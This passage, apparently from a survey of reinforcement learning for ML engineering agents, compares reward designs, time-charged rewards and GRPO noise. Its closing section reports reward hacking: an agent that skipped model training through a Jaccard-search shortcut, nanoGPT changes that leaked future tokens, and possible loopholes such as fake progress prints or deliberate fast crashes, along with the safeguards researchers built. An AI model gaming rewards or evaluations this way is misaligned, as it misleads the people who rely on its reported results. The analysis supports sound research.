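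One possible reason for the decline is that the weighting can't recover programs that time out. Another is that it multiplies bad results as well as good ones, so a 100-second program that crashes at the last step gets a hundred times the penalty of one that crashes after a second. Some of the decline may also be harmless, since an agent can learn to implement the same method in more efficient code.

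The ablation compares average run times, so it is better evidence that the correction changed which programs the agent chose than that it raised the final scores. It also doesn't show which mechanism caused the drift. One could test this by running the same training but waiting for every program to finish. If run times fell just as fast, missing samples couldn't be the cause.

### Charging for time

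The duration-aware gradient treats the preference for fast programs as an error. Sherry Yang, the lead author of that work, has since helped develop a method that deliberately encourages such a preference. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, train the agent to earn as much reward as possible per unit of time. They define the reward rate of a policy as

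$$\rho(\pi) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta]}$$

where $r$ is the reward for an action and $\delta$ is its duration. (This $\rho$ is unrelated to the probability ratio in PPO.) Reward-rate Policy Gradient, or RPG, doesn't divide each reward by its duration. It charges for time at an estimated rate $\hat{\rho}$ and gives PPO the relative reward

$$\tilde{r} = r - \hat{\rho}\,\delta$$

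Suppose one program scores 0.80 in 100 seconds and another scores 0.75 in 10 seconds. The slow one has the higher relative reward as long as

$$0.80 - 100\hat{\rho} > 0.75 - 10\hat{\rho}, \quad\text{or}\quad \hat{\rho} < \frac{0.05}{90} \approx 0.00056$$

The table shows the relative rewards at different rates.

| Rate per second | 0.80 in 100 seconds | 0.75 in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
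| 0.0001 | 0.790 | 0.749 |
| 0.00056 | 0.744 | 0.744 |
| 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.075 | −6.70 | 0.00 |

The rate at which reward is subtracted for time should equal the best policy's reward per unit of time, but nobody knows that before finding the best policy. One solution is to start with a guess, find the program with the highest relative reward at that rate, and use that program's reward per unit of time as the next guess. Starting from zero, the slow program wins, and its rate is 0.80/100 = 0.008. At 0.008, the fast program wins, and its rate is 0.75/10 = 0.075. At 0.075, the fast program still wins, so the process stops.

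### Estimating the rate from past runs

A language model can write too many programs to find the best one exactly, so RPG estimates the rate from its history. At each training step, it fits a joint probability distribution to the accumulated rewards and the logarithms of the accumulated times. Evidence from earlier steps loses 70% of its weight with each new step, so the estimate mostly reflects the last few. RPG then simulates 1,000 batches from this distribution, divides the total reward by the total time in each, and takes the 95th percentile of the results. It uses a high percentile to approximate what Tian and Yang call the greedy policy, which always picks the best program at the current rate.

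The rate also affects which solutions the agent builds on. RPG keeps up to 1,280 past solutions, ranks them by relative reward and puts the top 128 into the next prompts for the agent to improve. A slow program therefore gets a lower reward and is less likely to be refined.

Unlike the early-finisher system, RPG runs all 128 programs of a batch through a queue, 16 at a time. A slow program can hit the time limit, but faster ones don't take its place in the batch. RPG counts a failed program as having used the whole time limit and gives it a penalty of −10, so the agent can't save time by crashing early.

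### What the two theorems guarantee

Tian and Yang prove two theorems about a simplified problem, a series of unrelated one-step choices with known average rewards and durations. The first concerns errors in the estimated rate. Let $\rho^*$ be the best achievable rate, let $R$ be the longest possible duration divided by the shortest, and suppose every estimate is within a factor of $1+\gamma$ of the greedy policy's true rate. In the long run, the estimates then satisfy

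$$\left(1 - \frac{R\gamma}{1+\gamma}\right)\rho^* \;\le\; \rho_k \;\le\; (1+\gamma)\,\rho^*$$

With no error ($\gamma = 0$), they reach $\rho^*$ exactly after a finite number of steps, as in the example with two programs.

The lower limit is weak when durations vary a lot. If the slowest program takes 100 times as long as the fastest, an error of 1% reduces the guarantee to about 1% of $\rho^*$. On most of the Kaggle tasks, Tian and Yang allow run times from 0.1 to 600 seconds, a ratio of 6,000, so the lower limit is above zero only if the error is below about 0.02%.

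The second theorem concerns the policy. It assumes exact greedy rates and an update called the natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step for how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. Under these conditions, the average estimated rate $\bar{\rho}_k$ approaches the best rate, with a gap of at most

$$\rho^* - \bar{\rho}_k \le C\,(k+1)^{-1/R}$$

after $k$ updates, where $C$ is a constant. Once the gap is small enough, the probability of the best action in each situation rises towards 1.

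This proves that the method eventually converges, but gives little information about how quickly. If the slowest action takes twice as long as the fastest, halving the limit on the gap requires about four times as many updates. If the slowest takes 100 times as long, halving the limit requires $2^{100}$ times as many. Actual convergence can be much faster than this worst case. In Tian and Yang's simulations, the method did at least as well as a 2007 algorithm that searches through every possible policy.

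Neither theorem directly covers the language-model experiments. The experiments use PPO, which Tian and Yang describe as an approximation of the natural policy gradient. They also use a penalty of −10 for failures, whereas the theorems assume that rewards are never negative. The theorems therefore give some reason to expect that a greedy rate is a sensible target, but no guarantee for the trained agent.

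### Results on Kaggle tasks

Tian and Yang trained Qwen3.5-4B separately on each of the 22 MLE-bench Lite tasks, three times with RPG and three times with plain RL. Plain RL uses the same system but sets the price of time to zero. They report that RPG performed 19.2% better on average, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements.

The 19.2% is the average relative change in mean score over the 20 remaining tasks. Each training run contains 128 chains of attempts, in which the agent keeps revising earlier solutions. Tian and Yang add up the time each chain has spent running programs and compute the mean score across chains at 200-second intervals. They compare the two methods at a final time chosen to cover 95% of the chains. The 19.2% doesn't mean that RPG won on all 20 tasks, and it isn't a change in the medal rate.

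Relative changes are also hard to average across different metrics. Lowering an error from 0.727 to 0.469 counts as a 35% improvement, while raising an accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as less than 6%, even though it halves the mistakes. A few tasks with error metrics can therefore account for much of the average.

Those two errors come from a task of identifying the authors of horror stories. The plain RL agent combined two kinds of text features and trained 1,200 gradient-boosted trees in 13 seconds, with an error of 0.727. The RPG agent used word counts with logistic regression and reached 0.469 in 5 seconds. The faster program was also the better one here, whereas in the pizza experiment, choosing logistic regression was the failure that the duration-aware gradient was meant to prevent.

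The setup suits fast methods. Each program gets two processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, and has to finish within 10 minutes on most tasks. Both agents are prompted to save time by training on part of the data or on fewer features. A large neural network has little chance to perform well under these conditions, so the results may not apply to agents with GPUs and several hours per run.

### Results on nanoGPT

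Tian and Yang also tested RPG on the nanoGPT speed contest, which has a target loss of 3.28. The agent starts from past leaderboard entries and describes one change at a time. A separate model, GPT 5.6 Terra, edits the code.

The reported 85.7% improvement is in the margin below a loss of 3.28, not in the loss itself or the training time. For example, if plain RL reached a loss of 3.270, its margin would be 0.010. A margin 85.7% larger would be 0.0186, giving a loss of 3.2614, which is less than 0.3% lower.

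Unlike on the Kaggle tasks, the plain RL agent also pays for time. Once it reaches the target, its reward falls by 1 for every second and rises by 20 for every 0.001 of further reduction in loss, down to 3.25. RPG's reward rises by about 0.101 for the same reduction, and its price of time comes from past runs, measured as the reduction in loss from a starting value of 10. For a run that reaches 3.28 in 1,000 seconds, this is

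$$\frac{10 - 3.28}{1{,}000} \approx 0.0067 \text{ per second}$$

At that rate, a 0.001 change in loss counts as much as 15 seconds of run time. For a 1,500-second run, the longest allowed, it counts as much as about 23 seconds. Both agents therefore trade time against loss at similar rates once they reach the target.

This makes it hard to attribute the result to the reward rate. The two rewards also differ in scale and in how they treat runs that miss the target, and either difference could have affected learning. Each method had only two repetitions of 10 training steps, so chance is another plausible explanation.

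### Which programs should the agent prefer?

Suppose one program scores 0.80 in 100 seconds and another scores 0.75 in 10 seconds. The duration-aware gradient favors the first because its objective is still the score, and it uses run time only to correct for how often each program reaches the learner. RPG's objective includes time, so it favors the second program at any rate above 0.00056 per second.

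In that example, RPG's estimated rate would be far above the threshold. If most past runs resembled the fast program, the rate would be around 0.075 per second, and the time penalty for any run longer than about 13 seconds would exceed the perfect score of 1. The rate is this high because it treats rewards as if they add up. Ten programs that each score 0.75 earn a total of 7.5 in 100 seconds, while the slow program earns 0.80. On Kaggle only the best submission counts, so nine of those ten are worth nothing unless they help the agent find a better one.

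RPG is a better fit when quick attempts do lead to improvements, or when the trained program has to run often and cheaply. For a competition with a 24-hour limit, a fixed price would be easier to justify. Someone willing to spend an hour of computing for an extra 0.05 would set it at

$$\frac{0.05}{3{,}600} \approx 0.000014 \text{ per second}$$

and the 100-second program would win easily. Tian and Yang's Kaggle experiments compare their estimated rate only with a price of zero, so they don't show whether estimating the rate works better than choosing one.

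## Turning scores, errors and crashes into one reward

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each outcome, but a run may return an accuracy, an error measured in dollars, a crash report or nothing. Many of a small model's early programs fail, some of them narrowly. Yang and colleagues point out that a program that trains a good model but saves its predictions in the wrong place gets the same test score as one that can't load the data.

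The simplest reward would be 1 for beating the starting script and 0 otherwise. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for designing learning algorithms, argues that this reward gives too little information to train on. On most of its tasks, most submissions don't beat the starting script, so they would all earn 0 and training couldn't favor the better ones among them.

### Putting metrics on one scale

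A common solution is to measure each score against two reference points. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) uses the score of a do-nothing submission, $s_0$, and the gold-medal threshold:

$$100 \times \frac{s - s_0}{s_{\text{gold}} - s_0}$$

If doing nothing gives an error of 0.9 and gold requires 0.3, an error of 0.6 gives $100 \times (-0.3)/(-0.6) = 50$. The two minus signs cancel, so the formula works whether a metric should go up or down.

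Some metrics also need a nonlinear transformation. *AI4AI-Bench* takes the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, so halving the perplexity counts the same whether it falls from 100 to 50 or from 20 to 10.

Neither scale specifies the reward for a crash. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, a crashed attempt gets no score and uses up one try. The best result of a run can be picked without scoring crashes, but a training update needs a numerical reward for them too.

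### Rewarding the change in score

Liu and colleagues reward each of ML-Agent's actions separately:

$$R(s_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{invalid action or error} \\ 0 & \text{valid action that edits nothing, or resource failure} \\ \dfrac{m_{t+1} - m_t}{m_{\text{best}} - m_{\text{init}}} & \text{edit that runs successfully} \end{cases}$$

Here $m_t$ and $m_{t+1}$ are the scores before and after the edit, $m_{\text{init}}$ is the starting script's score, and $m_{\text{best}}$ is the best human score. An edit that closes a tenth of the gap between the starting score and the best human score earns a reward of 0.1.

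The formula has no lower limit, so a working script can earn less than a crash. In the denoising example, a lower learning rate raised the error from 0.0838 to 0.2621. If the starting script had an error of 0.12 and the best human 0.02, the reward for that change would be

$$\frac{0.2621 - 0.0838}{0.02 - 0.12} \approx -1.78$$

The penalty for a crash would have been only 1. The penalty for a lower score also depends on the denominator, which is the gap between the starting script's score and the best human score. When that gap is small, even a slight drop in score can produce a very large negative reward.

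### Partial credit from print statements

Yang and colleagues give a valid submission its raw score from the grader, with the sign flipped if lower is better. A failed program earns

$$r = -10 + 0.1k$$

where $k$ is the number of stages it completed. To count the stages, they give each program to a frozen copy of the original language model and ask it to insert up to seven print statements. These report that the program has imported its packages, loaded the data, defined a model, computed a training loss, trained the model, computed a test loss and predicted the test labels. The environment runs the altered program and searches its output for the messages.

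A program that prints all seven messages but saves its file in the wrong place earns −9.3, while one that fails on its first import earns −10. The prompt calls for the two loss messages only if the program computes those losses, so a program that correctly omits them can earn less partial credit than one that prints them.

The copy that inserts the messages has to stay frozen. If the agent inserted them itself, training would reward it for printing messages without doing the work. Even with a frozen copy, the agent's own code could still print them.

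Raw scores work here because Yang and colleagues train a separate model for each task, so scores from different tasks never mix. They tried rescaling rewards to between 0 and 1 and saw no significant difference. Most of their metrics stay between −1 and 1 after the sign flip, but not all. When the task was to predict which chatbot answer people prefer, the untrained model's submissions in the AIDE scaffold had an error of 11.48. Such a submission would earn −11.48, less than a program that failed completely would. A house-price error in the thousands of dollars would make the reward far lower still.

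### Milestones

Zhou and colleagues give one reward for a whole attempt:

$$r = 0.1f + 0.3v + 0.1\,\mathbb{I}_{\text{median}} + 0.2\,\mathbb{I}_{\text{bronze}} + 0.2\,\mathbb{I}_{\text{silver}} + 0.1\,\mathbb{I}_{\text{gold}}$$

The format score $f$ is the share of steps in which the agent puts its reasoning inside the required tags, and $v$ is 1 if the attempt ends with a valid submission. Each $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the submission passes the corresponding threshold. With perfect formatting, a valid submission below the median earns 0.4, and passing the four thresholds in turn raises the reward to 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0.

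Zhou and colleagues write that they give the higher tiers more weight, but going from silver to gold adds only 0.1. Passing the median adds the same amount, and a valid file adds three times as much. The reward therefore emphasizes reliability and solid performance more than excellence.

Since the milestones depend on how the attempt ends, a crash in the fifth turn doesn't lower the reward if the agent repairs the script later. ML-Agent's step-wise reward subtracts 1 for the same crash, regardless of what would have happened afterwards.

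### Leaderboard position plus improvement

Cai and colleagues start from HumanRank, $s = 1 - p/N$. Invalid submissions earn 0. Valid ones earn

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,s + \alpha \max\left(0,\ \frac{s - s_p}{1 - s_p}\right), \qquad \alpha = 0.3$$

where $s_p$ is the HumanRank of the script that the agent was asked to improve. (The original adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) The second term is the share of the remaining distance to the top that the agent covered. For first drafts and repairs, $s_p$ is 0 and the whole formula reduces to $s$.

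A submission in last place has $p = N$, so both terms are 0 and it earns the same reward as a crash. If four programs in a group crash and the other four finish last, all eight rewards are equal and GRPO gets no training signal from the difference. SandMLE's reward would separate the two outcomes by 0.3. Only last place ties with a crash, because beating even one competitor lifts the reward above 0, and GRPO's normalization can turn that small difference into a full-size advantage. Despite the tie, Cai and colleagues' agent reached a valid submission rate of 100% on MLE-bench Lite.

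### The same five outcomes under each design

None of the four groups tested its reward against another group's, but a worked example shows how the rewards differ. Suppose a competition has 200 entries, ranked by accuracy. The starting script reaches 0.80, which puts it in 120th place, and the best human reaches 0.90. The median is 0.82, and the medal thresholds are 0.85 for bronze, 0.87 for silver and 0.89 for gold. The agent edits the script, which then either fails or reaches 0.78 (140th place), 0.81 (110th) or 0.88 (20th).

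| Outcome | ML-Agent | Yang and colleagues | SandMLE | AceGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import error | −1 | −10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Out of memory while training | 0 | −9.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Valid but worse (0.78) | −0.2 | 0.78 | 0.4 | 0.21 |
| Small gain (0.81) | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.4 | 0.34 |
| Large gain (0.88) | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.9 | 0.88 |

The SandMLE column assumes that formatting is perfect, that the attempt ends with the listed outcome, and that no valid file remains from an earlier turn. Differences within a column matter more than the absolute numbers, because PPO and GRPO both compare each reward with the policy's usual reward.

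SandMLE's thresholds give scores of 0.78 and 0.81 the same reward, since both are below the median. This removes some noise, because a one-point improvement may be luck. But a long series of small, real improvements also earns no extra reward until one crosses a threshold.

The designs also differ in how much risk they encourage. Suppose the agent can choose between a safe edit that always gives the small gain and a bold edit that gives the large gain but sometimes fails with an import error. Under ML-Agent's reward, the bold edit has the higher expected reward as long as its failure probability $q$ satisfies

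$$0.8(1-q) - q > 0.1, \quad\text{or}\quad q < 0.39$$

The same calculation gives limits of about 61% for AceGRPO, 63% for SandMLE and 0.6% for Yang and colleagues. With a penalty of −10, an agent should turn down an eight-point improvement in accuracy if the attempt fails just 1% of the time. Such a large penalty may suit a 3-billion-parameter model that hasn't yet learned to write working code, but later in training it discourages more ambitious programs that could score higher.

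Even with ML-Agent's penalty of −1, reading a file has a higher expected reward than an edit that earns 0.1 when it works but crashes more than about 9% of the time.

### Memory failures and timeouts

A program that exceeds its memory or time limit may contain no mistake, since it might have worked on a larger machine. Liu and colleagues therefore give such failures a neutral reward of 0.

A reward of 0 is neutral only if the expected reward is also 0. In the earlier example where 30% of edits crash, the expected reward for an edit was −0.265. Running out of memory in that state earns a reward of 0, which is an advantage of +0.265, so the update makes oversized networks more likely. In a state where the expected reward is 0.1, the same failure has an advantage of −0.1.

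Excluding timed-out attempts from the update, as Zhou and colleagues do, is closer to neutral because it neither encourages nor discourages what the agent did. But it also discards any useful steps the agent took before the timeout and wastes the sandbox time spent on them.

In AceGRPO, a program that times out before it writes a submission earns 0, like any other failure. In Yang and colleagues' design, the same program would earn −10 plus credit for the stages it reached, so a program still training its network at the deadline would get about −9.7. Both designs discourage the agent from writing slow programs, including good ones that needed slightly more time.

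Tian and Yang have a special reason to count failures as using the full time limit, because their method deducts reward for the time a program takes. When the deduction per second equals the best achievable reward per second, the most efficient program has a relative reward of exactly 0 and all others are below it. If failures earned 0, a script that crashed on its first line would tie with the most efficient program and beat the rest.

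### When noise passes for signal

SandMLE and AceGRPO both feed their rewards into GRPO, whose normalization can give a tiny difference in reward the same weight as a large one. Rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.51 have a mean of 0.505 and a standard deviation of 0.005, so their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as for rewards of 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) states more generally that adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the advantages, provided the rewards aren't all equal.

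A difference of 0.01 is often smaller than the measurement error, which is about 0.013 for an accuracy of 80% even with 1,000 test samples. The two attempts with 0.51 may have done better only by chance, but the update reinforces them as strongly as if the other two had crashed.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models this by splitting each reward into a true value $f_i$ and noise $\varepsilon_i$ with variance $\tau^2$:

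$$r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \sigma_r^2 \approx \text{Var}(f) + \tau^2$$

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.013. If the true scores in a group of attempts have a standard deviation of 0.10, about 98% of the variance in rewards reflects real differences. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.005, only about 13% does. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which scales both groups to the same size. Without that division, typical advantages would be about seven times smaller in the second group than in the first.

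*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the minimum squared error in GRPO's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, other things being equal. Compressing the rewards into a tenth of their original range makes this minimum 100 times as high.

HumanRank can amplify noise even before GRPO does, particularly on crowded leaderboards, where small differences in score mean the least. If 300 of 1,000 competitors have accuracies within 0.002 of each other, a lucky gain of 0.002 can raise the reward by 0.3.

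Thresholds prevent much of this, but in SandMLE a small formatting error can still determine the update. Suppose four attempts all earn silver, and one omits the reasoning tags in one of its 20 turns. The rewards are 0.900, 0.900, 0.900 and 0.895. After normalization, the attempt with the missing tags has an advantage of −1.73 and the others have +0.58. The difference comes entirely from the missing tags, even if that attempt trained the best model of the four.

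When one script in a group crashes, small differences between the working scripts have little effect on the update. Rewards of 0, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.51 give advantages of −1.73, 0.55, 0.59 and 0.59, so the update mostly teaches the agent not to crash. As the agent becomes more reliable, fewer groups contain a crash, so more updates depend on small differences in score. Noise in the scores is therefore likely to be a bigger problem late in training than at the start.

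### Ways to limit the noise

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares two variants of GRPO. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the group with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 has advantages of ±0.005, 50 times smaller than those of the group with rewards of 0 and 0.5. DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal. This avoids empty updates, but DAPO still keeps the group with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 because they differ slightly.

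*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* analyzes another option, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If that standard deviation is 0.25, the noisy group's advantages shrink to ±0.02.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports training a chat model on another model's noisy ratings of its answers. Removing the division raised the chat model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of chat answers, from 48.7% to 52.6%, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. ML engineering has both kinds of reward, because a crash is unambiguous but a one-point difference between working scripts is often hard to interpret.

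The division also helps on tasks where all good solutions score between 0.990 and 0.995, because without any rescaling the agent would barely learn from them. Rewards that already share a scale, like HumanRank, need this rescaling less.

AceGRPO's adaptive sampling gives some protection by making repeat visits to states with low learnability potential less likely. The group with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 has a potential of about 0.0025, so even at the lowest temperature the sampler is only 3% more likely to choose its state again than to choose one with zero potential. But the first visit still produces a full-size update.

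### Testing ML-Agent's reward

When Liu and colleagues trained ML-Agent without their reward design, its average gain fell from 18.01% to 9.77% on held-in tasks and from 15.91% to −1.65% on held-out ones. They also removed one component at a time and published results for eight tasks. The averages below are calculated from those results.

| Reward | Average gain, eight tasks | CIFAR-10 | Identifying whales |
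|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 19.5% | 33.8% | 72.9% |
| No neutral reward for resource failures | 9.2% | 13.6% | 28.1% |
| Binary reward in place of the scaled change | 4.9% | 17.6% | 23.2% |
| No format component | −1.0% | 11.0% | 2.8% |

The full design did best on all eight tasks. The large drop without the format component is plausible, since the agent must write every action in a strict format.

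The result for resource failures is harder to believe. Liu and colleagues write that removing the neutral reward for these failures had minimal impact because they are rare, yet the average gain fell by more than half. Either these failures matter much more than Liu and colleagues say, or two training runs with nearly the same reward can differ by 10 points by chance. If the difference is due to chance, the other drops in the table are also less certain than they look. Winning on all eight tasks doesn't rule this out, because one lucky training run would help on every task. Repeating each run with different random seeds would settle the question.

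### Testing partial credit

Yang and colleagues compared training with and without partial credit on three tasks. With partial credit, the average task score rose faster and levelled off sooner. On a task of diagnosing plant diseases from photographs, one training run never produced a valid solution. They saw this kind of failure more often without partial credit.

The plotted scores leave out the partial credit, so the agent can't raise them merely by printing messages. However, they count every invalid program as −10, so they mainly measure how often programs are valid. If 60% of programs are valid and those programs have an average accuracy of 0.80, the average score is −3.52. Raising the valid share to 90% adds 3.24 to the average, while raising the accuracy to 0.90 instead adds only 0.06. The experiment is good evidence that partial credit helps a small model write working programs sooner,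 but it provides little evidence about whether those programs train better models.

It also leaves out the tasks where partial credit could help most. Yang and colleagues chose tasks on which the untrained model produced at least one valid solution in 128 tries. On harder tasks, where every try fails, a reward based only on the final score would be the same for every program, so the model could learn only from partial credit.

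### Testing the milestones

Zhou and colleagues compared their milestones with a sparse reward that gives 0.1 for correct format, 0.9 for a gold medal, and nothing for intermediate results. The table converts their percentages to numbers of tasks out of the 22 in MLE-bench Lite.

| Model size | Medals, untrained | Medals, sparse reward | Medals, milestones | Valid files, sparse reward | Valid files, milestones |
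|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 3 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 14 |
| 14B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 17 | 17 |
| 30B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 19 | 22 |

Training with the sparse reward added no medals at any model size. This would be expected if gold is rare, because the rewards in most groups of four attempts would then differ only because of formatting. Models trained with the milestones did better at all three sizes, winning 16 medals in total against 10 with the sparse reward. The gap could be partly chance, but the 14B model beat the median human on seven tasks with the sparse reward and six with the milestones.

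The comparison supports giving some reward before an agent reaches gold, but it doesn't show which milestones matter. Most of the benefit might come from the credit for a valid file. The comparison also doesn't include a continuous score, so it doesn't show whether using thresholds to hide small gains does more good than harm.

### Testing the improvement term

Cai and colleagues varied the weight $\alpha$ of the improvement term in runs of 200 updates.

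| Setting | Valid submissions | HumanRank (× 100) | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 84.9% | 48.8 | 27.3% |
| $\alpha = 0$ | 92.4% | 46.5 | 19.7% |
| $\alpha = 0.3$ | 97.0% | 59.4 | 37.3% |
| $\alpha = 0.6$ | 93.2% | 51.7 | 29.6% |

They conclude that rewarding only the absolute score gives the agent too little incentive to refine its solutions, and that a weight of 0.6 makes the reward too sensitive to small, noisy gains.

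The size of the effect is surprising, because GRPO's normalization cancels most of what $\alpha$ does. For first drafts and repairs, the reward is $s$ for any $\alpha$. If all eight programs in a group improve on the previous script, changing $\alpha$ only scales and shifts their rewards together, which leaves the advantages unchanged. The same is true if none of them does. $\alpha$ affects the advantages only in groups where some programs improve on the previous script and others don't.

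Even there, the effect can be modest. In a group with four of the outcomes from the worked example (the import error, the worse script, the small gain and the large gain), the advantages with $\alpha = 0$ are −1.27, −0.35, 0.12 and 1.50. With $\alpha = 0.3$, they are −1.10, −0.45, −0.05 and 1.61. The improvement term slightly raises the large gain's advantage and turns the small gain's advantage from barely positive to barely negative.

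The weight also affects which states the adaptive sampler chooses, since the sampler uses rewards before normalization, and this effect could add up over 200 updates. But chance could also explain much of the 7.7-point gap between $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 8.6 points between evaluations of the full method. The gap between $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0$ is 17.6 points, so the evidence that the improvement term helps is stronger than the evidence that 0.3 is the best weight.

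## Reward earned without doing the task

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Researchers training ML engineering agents have described four cases. Models hacked the reward in two of them, a tweet task and a language-model speed contest. In the other two, the researchers noticed a loophole in their own reward and closed it.

### A solution that trains no model

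In the tweet-sentiment task, a program receives a tweet and its sentiment and must pick out the phrase that expresses the sentiment. The grader compares the program's phrase with the correct one using Jaccard similarity, the number of words the two phrases share divided by the total number of distinct words across them. If the correct phrase is "so happy" and the program returns "so happy today", it scores 2/3.

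Yang and colleagues wanted their agent to train a model on the labelled tweets. Instead, it settled on a program that computed Jaccard similarity itself and searched the test input for the best phrase. The test file doesn't contain the correct phrases, so the agent earned a genuine score, but without training a model.

They attribute this to limited feedback. Loading the training data correctly can be hard for a 3-billion-parameter model, and a program that fails at that stage gets the same low reward as any other failed program. A program that never opens the training data avoids that risk.

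The proposed remedy is partial credit for stages such as loading the data and training a model. This helps the agent learn to write programs that train models, but it doesn't reduce the reward for the shortcut. A valid program earns its raw score, so a shortcut that scores 0.4 still earns more than a program that trains a good model but saves its predictions in the wrong place, which earns −9.3. With the full method, the agent scored 0.596 on this task, compared with 0.448 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AIDE scaffold, but these scores don't show whether the agent's final program trained a model.

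### Two loopholes closed in advance

An agent could earn partial credit by printing the progress messages without doing the work, so Yang and colleagues have a frozen copy of the original model insert the messages instead.

The agent's own code could still print the messages that earn partial credit without doing the work, but it would gain little. All seven messages are worth only 0.7, while turning a complete failure into a valid submission is usually worth more than 9. Fake messages would matter mainly on a task where the agent never produces a valid file, because the programs' rewards would then differ only in partial credit.

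The other loophole appears when the reward includes a time penalty. Tian and Yang subtract an estimated rate $\hat{\rho}$ for every second a program runs. If a failed program earned 0, its relative reward would be $-\hat{\rho}\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is its duration, so failing faster would earn more. At a rate of 0.075 per second, a script that crashes after 0.1 seconds would get −0.0075, while a working program that scores 0.80 in 100 seconds would get −6.70. Tian and Yang present this as a consequence of the formula, not as something their agent did.

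They charge each failure the full time limit and subtract another 10. The penalty of 10 wouldn't be enough alone. An honest program that scores 0.80 in 200 seconds gets $0.80 - 15 = -14.2$, which is worse than the −10.0075 for an instant crash. With a 600-second limit, the full charge lowers the crash to

$$-10 - 0.075 \times 600 = -55$$

The time penalty for a valid program is capped at 600 seconds, so even the worst valid program scores at least 10 points more than one that crashes. However, a bug receives the same penalty as a deliberate crash, which discourages the agent from trying complicated programs.

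### Language models that saw the next token

Si and colleagues had language models propose changes to nanoGPT and scored each change by the reciprocal of the validation loss, which measures how well nanoGPT predicts each token from the ones before it. For speed, the program normally evaluates every position in a text at once, and a mask in the attention mechanism hides the later tokens. Si and colleagues write that "multiple times" during early development, a proposed architecture changed attention in a way that leaked future tokens.

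A model that can see the next token has little left to predict, so its loss falls sharply. Because the reward is the reciprocal of the loss, the effect on the reward is even larger. The best legitimate solution earned 0.318, but a leak that lowered the loss to 0.5 would earn 2.0.

In reinforcement learning, one such result could dominate an update. Si and colleagues use groups of 128 proposals for this task. If 127 proposals earned 0.3 and one leaking proposal earned 2.0, GRPO would give the leak an advantage of

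$$\sqrt{127} \approx 11.3$$

and each of the others about −0.09. It makes no difference whether the model intended the leak or made a mistake, because the update reinforces both equally.

Si and colleagues froze the evaluation settings and wrote a function that predicts one token at a time for the final validation. The model receives only the text so far, so future tokens can't leak. On a second task, improving the GRPO algorithm, they put the validation code in a separate file that the program implementing the ideas can't open or change.

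Tian and Yang's nanoGPT experiments needed similar protection, because each script computes and prints its own validation loss. The researchers reject edits that touch the validation logging, measure the running time from outside the script, and count changes to the validation tokens as failures. A separate language model also checks each edited script and votes three times. It runs at temperature 0, a setting that makes it choose its most likely answer, so if one vote is wrong, the other two usually will be too.

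### Overfitting to the scoring data

An agent can also get an inflated score without breaking any rule. Suppose it writes 100 scripts that are all truly 80% accurate and tests them on the same 1,000 validation examples. If their errors are independent, the highest-scoring script will score about 83%, but it will still be about 80% accurate on new data. Real scripts tend to make similar errors, which reduces the inflation.

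Reinforcement learning can also inflate scores through luck, because each update makes the agent more likely to write programs like those that scored well by chance. So it matters whether a study reports results on the same data it used to compute the reward.

| Study | Source of the reward | Source of the reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Test set of each task | The same test set |
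| Tian and Yang, Kaggle tasks | Test set of each task | The same test set |
| Si and colleagues | Validation set | The same validation set |
| Liu and colleagues | Nine training tasks | Three of those tasks and ten new ones |
| Cai and colleagues | 134 MLE-Dojo tasks | 22 other competitions |
| Zhou and colleagues | 848 synthetic tasks | 22 real competitions |

Yang and colleagues' comparison with larger models is the most exposed to this problem. Their agent trains on one task for one to three days, with the test grader scoring every valid program, and they report the best of its final 128 programs on the same test set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AIDE scaffold chose its submission without seeing a test score. The trained agent's average advantage of 22% therefore comes partly from better access to the grader. But luck can't explain the largest gains, such as an error of 0.124 instead of 0.436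 on leaf classification.

Tian and Yang include the previous program's test score in the next prompt. They do this both with and without the time penalty, so the comparison between the two methods is fair, but both sets of scores may be too high. Si and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether their best ideas work on other datasets or at larger scales.

Direct evidence on overfitting comes from agents with frozen weights. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), Bertran, Roth and Wu let Claude Opus agents search for better models on eight datasets, with only a validation score as feedback. To test for overfitting, they compressed each winning strategy into a prompt of 32 or 64 tokens and gave it to a new agent that had no validation data. The new agent largely matched the original performance. A strategy that depended on quirks of individual validation examples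 would be unlikely to fit into so few tokens.

The result changed when agents had access to the validation data and were told to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. This advantage disappeared when a new agent tried to reproduce the strategy from a short prompt.

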